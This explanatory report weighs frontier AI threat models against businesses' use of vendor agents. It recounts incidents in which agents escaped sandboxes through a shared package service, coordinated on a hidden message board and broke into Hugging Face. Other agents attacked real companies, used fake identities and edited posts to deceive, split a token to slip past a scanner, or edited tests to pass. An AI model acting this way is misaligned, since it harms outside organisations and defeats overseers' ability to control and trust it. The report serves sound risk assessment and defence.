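# How well frontier AI threat models apply to businesses using vendor agents

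## What frontier labs fear from agents, and how businesses use them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands, calling online services or sending messages. The companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, study how agents could cause severe harm. They do most of that work in their own tests and research systems. Most businesses buy agents as products and have them handle routine tasks using company logins. Each of the developers' fears is based on a threat model, a description of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and under which conditions. Whether a threat model fits an ordinary company depends largely on those conditions, which are easiest to see in a routine office task.

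### One task, from request to action

Suppose a supplier emails a company to ask why an invoice is still unpaid, and an accounts clerk asks an agent to find out and draft a reply. Software around the model, known as the harness, combines the clerk's request with the company's standing instructions, a list of available tools and any notes from earlier sessions, and sends it all to the model. The model outputs text that names a tool and an input for it, such as a mailbox search for this supplier. The harness turns that text into a real query, using a key that the company issued, and passes the results back. On its next turn, the model requests a lookup of the ledger entry, which shows that the invoice lacks a purchase-order number, and then drafts an explanation. Depending on its settings, the harness either waits for the clerk to approve the email or sends it at once.

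If the agent runs a short script, for example to compare the invoice with a spreadsheet, a careful setup confines the script to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what the agent's actions can reach. The script can open the spreadsheet but can't reach the payroll server.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same loop from the perspective of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera. It uses "orchestrator" for the part of the harness that converts a model's output into actions, and it treats safety as a property of the whole system of model, orchestrator, tools and data. Testing the model alone therefore leaves much about the system's safety unknown, because a model that is harmless with a read-only key can be costly with one that moves money.

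The company in the example uses a vendor agent, meaning one that it buys or rents from another firm. A developer trained the model, a vendor (often the same firm) built the harness, and the company, as the deployer, puts the agent to work and decides what the agent can reach. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) calls the deployer the owner and defines it as the entity that deploys the agent, grants it access to resources and bears accountability for its actions.

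Suppose the clerk also asks the agent to correct the invoice, but the agent's key only allows reading. The agent now has a blocked task, meaning one it cannot complete with its current access and tools. It can report the problem or look for another way to edit the invoice. Overreach is when an agent goes beyond what the user intended in order to finish a task, with no attacker involved.

### The frontier threat models

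Developers set out their fears in safety frameworks, which are company policies that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* summarizes these fears: people might steal, sabotage or manipulate the models or use them dangerously, or the models might cause harm autonomously.

The frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all cover help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy such weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also cover cyberattacks. The highest level on OpenAI's cyber scale is a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and build working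 attacks on them, without human help. In this threat model, the danger comes from a user whose instructions the agent follows.

Developers worry about theft of model weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights and requires several people to approve access. Anthropic recommends security for models that reach its more dangerous thresholds at roughly level four of a scale from the research institute RAND, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get in.

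Scheming means that an agent covertly pursues its own goal against the people it works for, and sabotage is the harm developers most fear from it. Anthropic's policy covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate capacity for autonomous work and subterfuge, enough that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For now, Anthropic applies this mostly to major AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Government and other high-stakes settings may follow. Google tracks a related capability, stealth and situational awareness, at a lower threshold than its critical ones. OpenAI puts the subject under "loss of control", the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and calls most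 of its tiers for that risk exploratory.

Sandbox escape, in which an agent reaches systems or networks that its sandbox should have blocked, belongs in the same category because OpenAI's definition includes evading a developer's or user's controls. This fear also has the most dramatic recent evidence. In 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

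Reward hacking is getting a good score without doing the task as intended. For example, an agent that has to make a failing software test pass might edit the test. Reward hacking is not one of the four risk categories in OpenAI's framework (cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control), but people who run agents and check the results have recorded it.

These frameworks cover only very large harms. OpenAI defines severe harm to include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and says it handles other risks through other policies. An agent that wiped a firm's customer database could bankrupt the firm without coming near either threshold. So when a developer finds a model's risk acceptable under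 its framework, buyers learn little about the risk of losses of the size they usually insure against.

Outside reviewers have found the frameworks weak even for managing the frontier risks they were written for. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their documents concentrate on preset categories. Their plans for dealing with loss of control read mostly as research directions. The scores are now dated, since Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since, and Google revised its own in April.

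The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A framework describes what a developer fears agents might do, but it isn't evidence that they do it. The broadest outside attempt to gather such evidence is the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how those companies use them. METR asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt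 harmful actions, and whether those attempts could succeed given the safeguards.

METR's main conclusion concerned "rogue deployments", in which agents keep running on their own although nobody knows about it or has allowed it. METR thought it plausible that the developers' internal agents could have started a very small one, and that they might have had a reason to. It judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

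The findings on behaviour matter more for a business. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached, sometimes egregiously, to finish them or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The common failure was therefore cutting corners to complete an assigned task, which is the kind of work companies routinely give agents.

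That evidence comes from February and March 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. METR has since run a second exercise, from August to October, and lists it in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### What ordinary deployments look like

METR describes agents doing serious engineering inside AI companies. When progress is easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program or searching for vulnerabilities, these agents complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks. The invoice query, by contrast, takes perhaps half a dozen tool calls.

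Researchers' test sets give some idea of the usual tasks and tools in office work. AgentDojo, which Zhang and Jiang used, has 97 user tasks covering banking, travel, a workplace suite and the chat service Slack. The agent's tools include sending money, sending email and updating a calendar. NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which Ghosh and colleagues studied, is narrower. It writes research reports by following a workflow its designers set in advance, and every run leaves a trace of its inputs, outputs and tool calls. The team published 10,796 of these traces.

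Zhang and Jiang collected several incidents and demonstrations that show what agents and simpler AI tools have been able to reach in practice. Security researchers showed that planted instructions could make Slack's AI assistant leak tokens from private channels, and that malicious calendar invitations could make Microsoft 365 Copilot forward sensitive email. At Meta, an agent posted to an internal forum without authorisation and exposed operational data for two hours. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot committed the airline to refund terms that nobody had authorised. By these accounts, the harm in all four cases came, or would have come, through a channel the owner had already opened, and none of the systems had to break out of a sandbox.

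The two papers draw on test sets and incidents rather than surveys of companies, so they don't show how many steps a typical business agent takes before a person intervenes, or how many firms let agents change records as well as read them. Incidents also over-represent failures that became public. A deployer can and should check its own logs for how many steps its agents take and whether they change records, because the answers vary so much between uses. A software team that leaves a coding agent running overnight, for example, is closer to METR's setting than to the accounts clerk's.

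There is some direct evidence that safety results transfer poorly between settings. Zhang and Jiang tested a safety gate that inspects an agent's actions before they take effect on two benchmarks. On AgentHarm, where users ask agents to help with crimes such as harassment or hacking, the gate caught all 176 harmful scenarios. On AgentDojo, where attacks typically harm the person or firm the agent works for, it stopped 4 of 27 attacks.

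The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 6% and 33%, but even 33% is far below 100%. The likely cause is that the gate relied on rules written for one set of tools, while the office tasks used another. A general-purpose language model acting as judge without such rules scored 63% and 59%. Better rules would not remove all of the difficulty. A filter can't distinguish a routine email that sends a file to the company's outside auditor from one that leaks it without information about whom the company trusts.

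### Five conditions and a formula

One can judge whether a laboratory finding applies to a company by comparing the two settings on five conditions. The table lists typical test conditions beside those of the invoice task.

| Condition | In frontier tests and research | In the invoice task | What it mostly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and its safeguards | Often an unreleased model, sometimes with safeguards reduced | A released model with the vendor's safeguards on | Chance of an attempt |
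| Whether the task can be done as set | Testers favour hard tasks | Usually yes; no, if the agent must correct a record it can only read | Chance of an attempt |
| How long the agent may run | Up to projects worth days or weeks of expert work | Minutes | Chance of an attempt |
| Credentials and network paths | A sandbox, with research systems nearby | Mailbox and ledger | Chance of success, size of loss |
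| Who checks it | Automated monitors of varying quality, and researchers | The clerk who reads the draft | Chance of success, size of loss |

The comparison matters partly because safeguards can differ between lab tests and business use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, the models ran with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full cyber abilities. Customers do not normally buy that configuration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separately covers containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment once outsiders have them.

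In the last row, the laboratories' protection is weaker than one might expect. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Monitors can cover a model's written reasoning, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. A clerk who skims forty drafts in a morning provides a different kind of protection, which is probably weaker against anything that doesn't show in the draft.

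The conditions feed into a simple estimate:

Expected harm = number of runs × chance of an attempt × chance that access lets it succeed × loss

A run is one task from request to finish. An attempt is any action that would cause the harm in question, whether it results from overreach, a planted instruction or a hidden goal. Ghosh and colleagues define risk similarly, as the likelihood and severity of a harm given the context and the controls. The formula splits their likelihood into two parts, using METR's distinction between whether agents would attempt harm and whether an attempt could succeed.

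In an example with invented numbers, a company's agent runs 20,000 invoice queries a year. In one run in 1,000, it tries to alter a ledger entry it should only read, and each bad entry costs $3,000 to find and repair. With a read-only key, one attempt in 100 still succeeds by some other route, so the expected harm is 20,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × $3,000, or $600 a year. With the same model and a key that can write to the ledger, nine attempts in ten succeed, and the expected harm is $54,000 a year.

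A laboratory finding usually helps estimate only one of these terms, the chance of an attempt, because it typically counts how often a model tried something it should not have. The tester chose the number of runs, success depended on the test environment's defences, and the loss was whatever the laboratory stood to lose, so none of those three numbers describes the buyer's company. However, a test of whether a model can break into a realistic corporate network gives some evidence about the chance of success, as does a real breach, provided that the company's defences resemble the ones that failed.

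A company needs to adjust even the chance of an attempt before using it. If agents overreach mainly when tasks are hard, a rate from a set of hard tasks will be too high for invoice queries. Tests can also miss rare attempts, because companies run agents far more often than testers do. If a developer sees no attempts in 500 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of runs. At that rate, 20,000 invoice queries a year would produce about 120 attempts.

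The terms in the formula also affect one another. Narrower credentials lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, but they leave the agent with more tasks it cannot finish, and METR's findings give some reason to expect more attempts when the work gets hard. Tight access is probably still the better choice in most cases, as the ledger example suggests, though a company that tightens it will probably see more refused actions in its logs. The formula gives an average, which describes many small, independent mistakes better than a fault shared by all runs. When a vendor updates a model or harness, all 20,000 queries get the new version, so a fault in the update can do a year's expected damage in an afternoon.

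## Sandbox escape in lab tests and in company systems

OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have described the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face in enough detail to show which conditions it depended on. Other developers and a government institute reported similar incidents that summer, some of which involved no sandbox escape.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. For each task, an agent gets real software with a known vulnerability and must turn it into a working attack, which it proves by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. The test has 898 tasks. Willison (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the two best models in the May 2026 paper that introduced the test solved only 157 and 120 of them.

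According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. Because software work often requires extra packages, the sandboxes could reach a package service inside OpenAI's network. This service was a copy of Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog. Artifactory could download packages from the internet, and many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential.

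The first signs of trouble appeared on May 8, during a training run, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files in Google Drive. Its sandbox blocked the internet, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, without success, to make Artifactory, the package service, fetch the files. On May 12, an agent that needed a protein database left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found notes like this and wrote their own. The shared credential let them exchange messages this way without exploiting a security flaw. By May 26, agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet through it.

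OpenAI had several chances to intervene. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July alerts were not aware of the board or its importance. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network scanning. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided to let the run continue. On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it offline. Responders then found signs of an administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service, and removed the shared credential from new runs. Cyber tests resumed on July 7.

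By July 8, agents had regained internet access through a different flaw in Artifactory. They also rebuilt the message board, this time by writing messages as folder names. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed in a public dataset, and it posted them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded specially made datasets that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal secrets and later to run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

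OpenAI missed the intrusion while it was happening. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On July 19, an alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 it connected this activity to the Hugging Face attack. By then, agents had also taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and had regained control of Artifactory with keys and code that earlier agents had left there.

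### Why so many agents took part

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

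OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most of them never used the board. Among those that did, participation in the attack spread quickly. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Some joined in after noting in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent held back for that reason, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

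The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. That would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how they got the flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that an automated scorer would check this. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on a search for solutions to copy. In either case, the attack served the assigned task and doesn't show that the agents had a long-term goal of their own.

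The researchers' counts are approximate. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, did much of the analysis and made some errors. Agents had also faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small tests. The investigation covered events only up to July 13.

Four conditions stand out in the two accounts. The clearest is that many of the tasks were impossible, or at least no model had solved them yet. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. The test's designers estimate that a larger share, 30–40%, is impossible by the intended route. The two figures may differ because an agent can sometimes get a flag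 in another way.

The second condition was time. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning than its products allow, and many ran for days. The more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and reach the message board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent, and training had sometimes rewarded it for probing its environment.

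Third, agents that should have been isolated from each other shared a service, and until July they shared a credential for it too. One agent's discovery could therefore help hundreds of others. Removing the credential did not solve the problem, because the rebuilt service let agents create folders without logging in.

The fourth condition was reduced safeguards. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests and without the detailed instructions that customers' agents get. OpenAI also did not run its monitors of written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, though OpenAI tuned the monitors with knowledge of what had gone wrong, and its staff had received earlier alerts and let the tests continue.

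It is hard to tell how much each condition contributed, because they occurred together and nobody has published an experiment that removes them one at a time. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that the cause was ordinary bad security. On this view, OpenAI put supposedly isolated agents next to a shared component with network access, and should have planned for the sandbox to fail. This is a good explanation of why the attempts succeeded, but not of why hundreds of agents tried this when nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A company that buys agents needs to understand both.

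### The same behaviour under production settings

OpenAI has tested how much its normal product settings would have helped, using an evaluation it built after the incident. The evaluation measures how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure outside its task. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the ChatGPT harness and its standard instructions. The technical report repeats this figure and adds that with the harness and instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the rate can drop to less than 1% of what it is with the short, generic instructions OpenAI uses in research.

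The two results are about the same size, since a hundredfold drop leaves 1%. They are the best evidence so far that findings from permissive tests overstate the risk from a finished product. However, both are OpenAI's own early results. OpenAI calls the Codex figure preliminary, and the ChatGPT figure deserves the same caution because it comes with no more detail. For both, OpenAI gives only the relative drop, without the underlying rates, the number of runs or the name of the model. It says the rate "can" drop this far, which may describe the best result rather than the average.

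The missing rates matter when a company runs many tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents attack infrastructure in 5% of runs under research settings. If the rate in office work were a hundred times lower, it would be one run in 2,000, and a company with 20,000 runs a year would see ten attacks. The real rate could be far lower, because most office tasks can be completed and don't call for hacking. It could also be higher than the test suggests if the company's agents work under conditions the test didn't include.

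Several such conditions are common in business. OpenAI tested its own harnesses, but a company can also rent a model and build a harness with a few lines of instructions, which might resemble the research baseline more than Codex. The evaluation used hacking tasks, so it doesn't show what an agent does when a spreadsheet task is blocked. OpenAI hasn't reported whether the drop holds over several days of work, or when other agents urge an agent to continue. No other developer has published the same comparison for the incidents described below.

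OpenAI points to two more protections. It says its filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as dangerous. It also has an automated reviewer that checks certain actions before an agent takes them, and in preliminary experiments the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The reviewer is probably more useful to an ordinary company, because a filter that looks for hacking requests is unlikely to stop a request to complete a spreadsheet, even if the agent later tries to get around a network block to do it.

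### Tests in which the network was open

OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, soon reported their own incidents. The agents in these cases reached the outside world by different routes than the agents in OpenAI's case, although the cases are often grouped together.

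| Who reported it | Intended network access | How agents reached outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An internal package service | Exploited unknown flaws in that service |
| Anthropic | None | Used internet access left open by mistake |
| Meta | None | Used internet access left open by mistake |
| AISI | Open internet | Used the access they had |

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in a total of six runs. The tests were hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

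In the most serious case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. It continued after recognising in its reasoning that the company was real. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third case, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic attributes the incidents more to the test setup than to the models' motives, but it also judges that Mythos 5 went too far regardless of what it believed about its environment.

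The attacks used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted had not noticed them. These attacks are in some ways more relevant to a business than the attack on Hugging Face, which required skilled work on unknown flaws. A wrong statement about the environment and an open connection were enough to make them possible, and company documentation is often wrong about environments and their connections.

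Meta's case had the same origin. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), in a letter to Meta's chief executive, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned Meta's sandboxing and monitoring. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). In a statement carried by The News, Meta said that a mistake by Irregular had given the model internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. Irregular said it was the same problem that Anthropic had reported and involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack. Google later confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, according to an article quoted by Willison (2026). Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two.

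AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had left internet access open to measure what the models could do with the tools a human attacker would have, and had also disabled their cyber filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that were outside the intended scope and aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The difference between the two models' rates may not be reliable, because most of the actions came from one long effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind.

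In that effort, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

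Some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible to solve within scope. AISI thinks this contributed to the misbehavior but isn't a full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. So agents seem more likely to try going out of scope when a task looks impossible, but a company can't assume that its agents will stay in scope whenever the task is possible.

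The reported rates range from six runs in 141,006 at Anthropic to ten in 122 at AISI, but they count different things. Anthropic counted actual break-ins, while AISI counted any out-of-scope action against real people or organisations, including failed ones, in a test where the internet was always available. Neither rate is a sensible estimate for a business. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, Anthropic and OpenAI both objected that AISI's conditions don't represent normal use. AISI agrees, and reported in August that it saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

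### An escape during a machine-learning task

The objection that safeguards were off is strong for tests in which developers told agents to hack something. It is even stronger for an episode in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview left a sandbox after a tester told it to try (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*, 2026), because companies don't normally give their agents that instruction. But OpenAI has published one case that is harder to dismiss.

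OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. A limited number of staff were using it internally, under monitoring. In an internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better method. OpenAI had told the model to post the results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then posted the result publicly.

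Nobody had asked this model to attack anything. It had two conflicting instructions, and a common obstacle, a network block, kept it from following one of them. Earlier models had run into the same block and given up. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. A company whose agent published an unreleased design or price list would have the same problem, because competitors may see the post before the company deletes it.

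In another task, the model tried to retrieve other participants' private solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. A security scanner recognised a login token in the model's code and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, which the code put back together when it ran. It told the user it did this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal access because of incidents like these. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations, the new protections caught considerably more of the bad actions. The actions they missed were minor, though some would still worry a company's IT department. In one case, the model connected to other running machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command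 that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

This case weakens the objection about safeguards without refuting it. It shows that an agent can escape a sandbox while doing ordinary technical work. However, the model was unreleased, and OpenAI had built it to be unusually persistent. OpenAI also doesn't specify which of its production safeguards were active, so the case can't show how often a product would do the same. The most useful lesson for buyers may be that a company should test its sandbox again when the vendor changes the model, because a sandbox that had been good enough for earlier models failed against this more persistent one.

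### A company coding agent under the five conditions

Suppose a software company asks a vendor's coding agent to update an old program overnight. The agent runs in a sandbox that blocks internet access but lets it install packages from an internal service. This fairly cautious setup resembles OpenAI's.

The company differs most from the labs in the first condition, the model and its safeguards. Its agent comes with the vendor's instructions and filters, which OpenAI's tests suggest can greatly reduce the chance of an escape attempt. This advantage shrinks if the company writes its own harness, switches off the automated reviewer, or runs an open-weight model, which it can download and run without the developer's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face attack shows that a model on sale can behave this way when its usual protections are missing.

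The second condition is whether the task can be done as set, and the company's tasks may resemble the labs' more than it expects. Although a hacking test with hundreds of unsolved tasks is unusual, it is not unusual for an old program to depend on a missing file or for a software test to need a server the sandbox can't reach. The spreadsheet agent in May faced this kind of problem. OpenAI says it is now training models to report broken tasks or stop safely, but a company can also tell the agent what to do when it is stuck and check how often its agents fail because of missing access.

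An agent that runs for a single night has much less time than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents contributed to that attack, and it took them about two and a half days to get from the first message on the main board to running commands on Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI's long-running model needed only an hour to find a way out of its sandbox. A time limit makes a large, coordinated attack less likely, and probably does little to stop one capable agent from escaping.

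The fourth condition, credentials and network paths, could make the company's position worse than a lab's. Even if a sandbox's own code is perfect and its network is blocked, an agent may escape through flaws in the services it can still reach. OpenAI's agents used several flaws, some of them previously unknown, in the package service Artifactory. A company that runs its own copy may have the same flaws until it installs JFrog's fixes. On July 19, the agents also used a recently published flaw in Linux, the operating system under their sandbox, to take control of the machine. A company could easily have the same widely available software around its own coding agent.

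Shared credentials create a similar problem. If every coding agent uses the same service account, one agent can find what another has left behind, and investigators will struggle to tell which agent did what. OpenAI's experience suggests replacing keys and deleting leftover files after an incident, as well as fixing the original vulnerability. Hugging Face's attackers also began with passwords that people had exposed publicly, which an agent with internet access can find without breaking into anything.

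Many companies will not use even this much isolation. If the coding agent needs the internet and a key to the company's code, it can do harm without escaping from anything, as the agents did in AISI's test. Counting sandbox escapes would miss that harm, so it is more useful to ask what the agent could reach if something went wrong, including through the services its sandbox allows it to use.

The last condition is who checks the agent. OpenAI had security staff and automated alerts but still took more than a week to connect its agents with the break-in. An ordinary company is unlikely to do better if its only check is a developer who reads the finished code in the morning, because the code may look fine whatever the agent did to produce it. The alerts that eventually worked at OpenAI and AISI came from general security monitoring, which picked up unusual credential use and outgoing traffic.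 A company can buy monitoring like that without access to the model's reasoning, but it also needs someone willing to stop the agent when an alert arrives.

The evidence gives companies little reason to expect hundreds of vendor agents to organise an attack on another firm overnight. Such an attack depended on a large number of nearly impossible hacking tasks, days of reasoning and missing safeguards, all in one place. Companies do face a smaller risk, which is that an agent that can't finish its task may look for a way around the block and find one through a shared service or an open connection. How often business agents do this is still unknown, but companies directly control several of the conditions that allow it. Before relying on a sandbox, a company should have someone try to reach the internet from inside it, using every service that the agent can use.

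## Reward hacking in training and in business tasks

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test without solving it, so the attack was an extreme case of reward hacking. Milder cases need no sandbox escape or hacking skill. For example, an office agent can report a job as done when it isn't. How likely a vendor agent is to do this depends partly on how its developer trained it.

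### How training strengthens a shortcut

Developers use reinforcement learning to train agents on tasks that software can score. The model attempts a task many times, and an automated grader scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of attempt that scored above average more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have to design these tasks carefully, or the model may learn an unintended solution that earns a high reward.

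As an invented example, suppose a model has to repair a program and gets one point if all the tests pass. In 95 of 100 attempts, it tries a real repair, and 19 of those pass. In the other five, it edits the tests, and all five pass. Test edits average 1 point, above the overall average of 0.24, while real repairs average 0.2, below it. Training therefore makes test edits more likely and real repairs less likely, even though repairs produced most of the passes.

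In a simplified model of training, each round changes the odds of a shortcut like this:

New odds = old odds × (pass rate of shortcuts ÷ pass rate of honest attempts)

Here the odds that an attempt edits the tests grow fivefold each round, so the share of attempts that do so rises from 5% to 21% after one round, 57% after two and 87% after three. Real training moves in smaller steps and covers many tasks at once, but it shifts the share in the same direction.

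If honest repairs worked 90% of the time, three rounds would raise the share of shortcuts only from 5% to about 7%. If the grader caught four out of five edited tests, shortcuts would pass no more often than honest repairs, so their share wouldn't grow. Shortcuts therefore spread fastest when the tasks are too hard for the model and the grader is easy to fool.

A company that uses a vendor agent normally doesn't run this process. The agent's parameters stay fixed while it works, so closing a ticket or pleasing a clerk doesn't strengthen any habit. But the agent still has the habits it learned in training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for a nonprofit that warns of extinction risk from AI, gives a harmless example. OpenAI trained a "Nerdy" persona using a scoring model that happened to give higher scores to text about goblins and similar creatures, and then used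 some of the resulting text to train new models. Several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins to users, even though those users had never rewarded them for it.

### Models that follow their grader

A model that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards can look exactly like one that does what its developer wants, as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained pairs of them on invented documents. In each pair, one copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping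 a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

A copy from earlier in training broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from late in training, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later copies also followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did, on average, across 14 coding evaluations.

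The 87% isn't an estimate for vendor agents, because these copies lacked a product's safety training and o3 is now an old model. For a buyer, the more useful result is that an agent's honesty may depend on what it expects a grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues add that this can vary by setting. A model might try to satisfy the user in an ordinary chat but reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training. A coding agent working in a repository full of automated tests is probably closer to its training than an agent that drafts emails.

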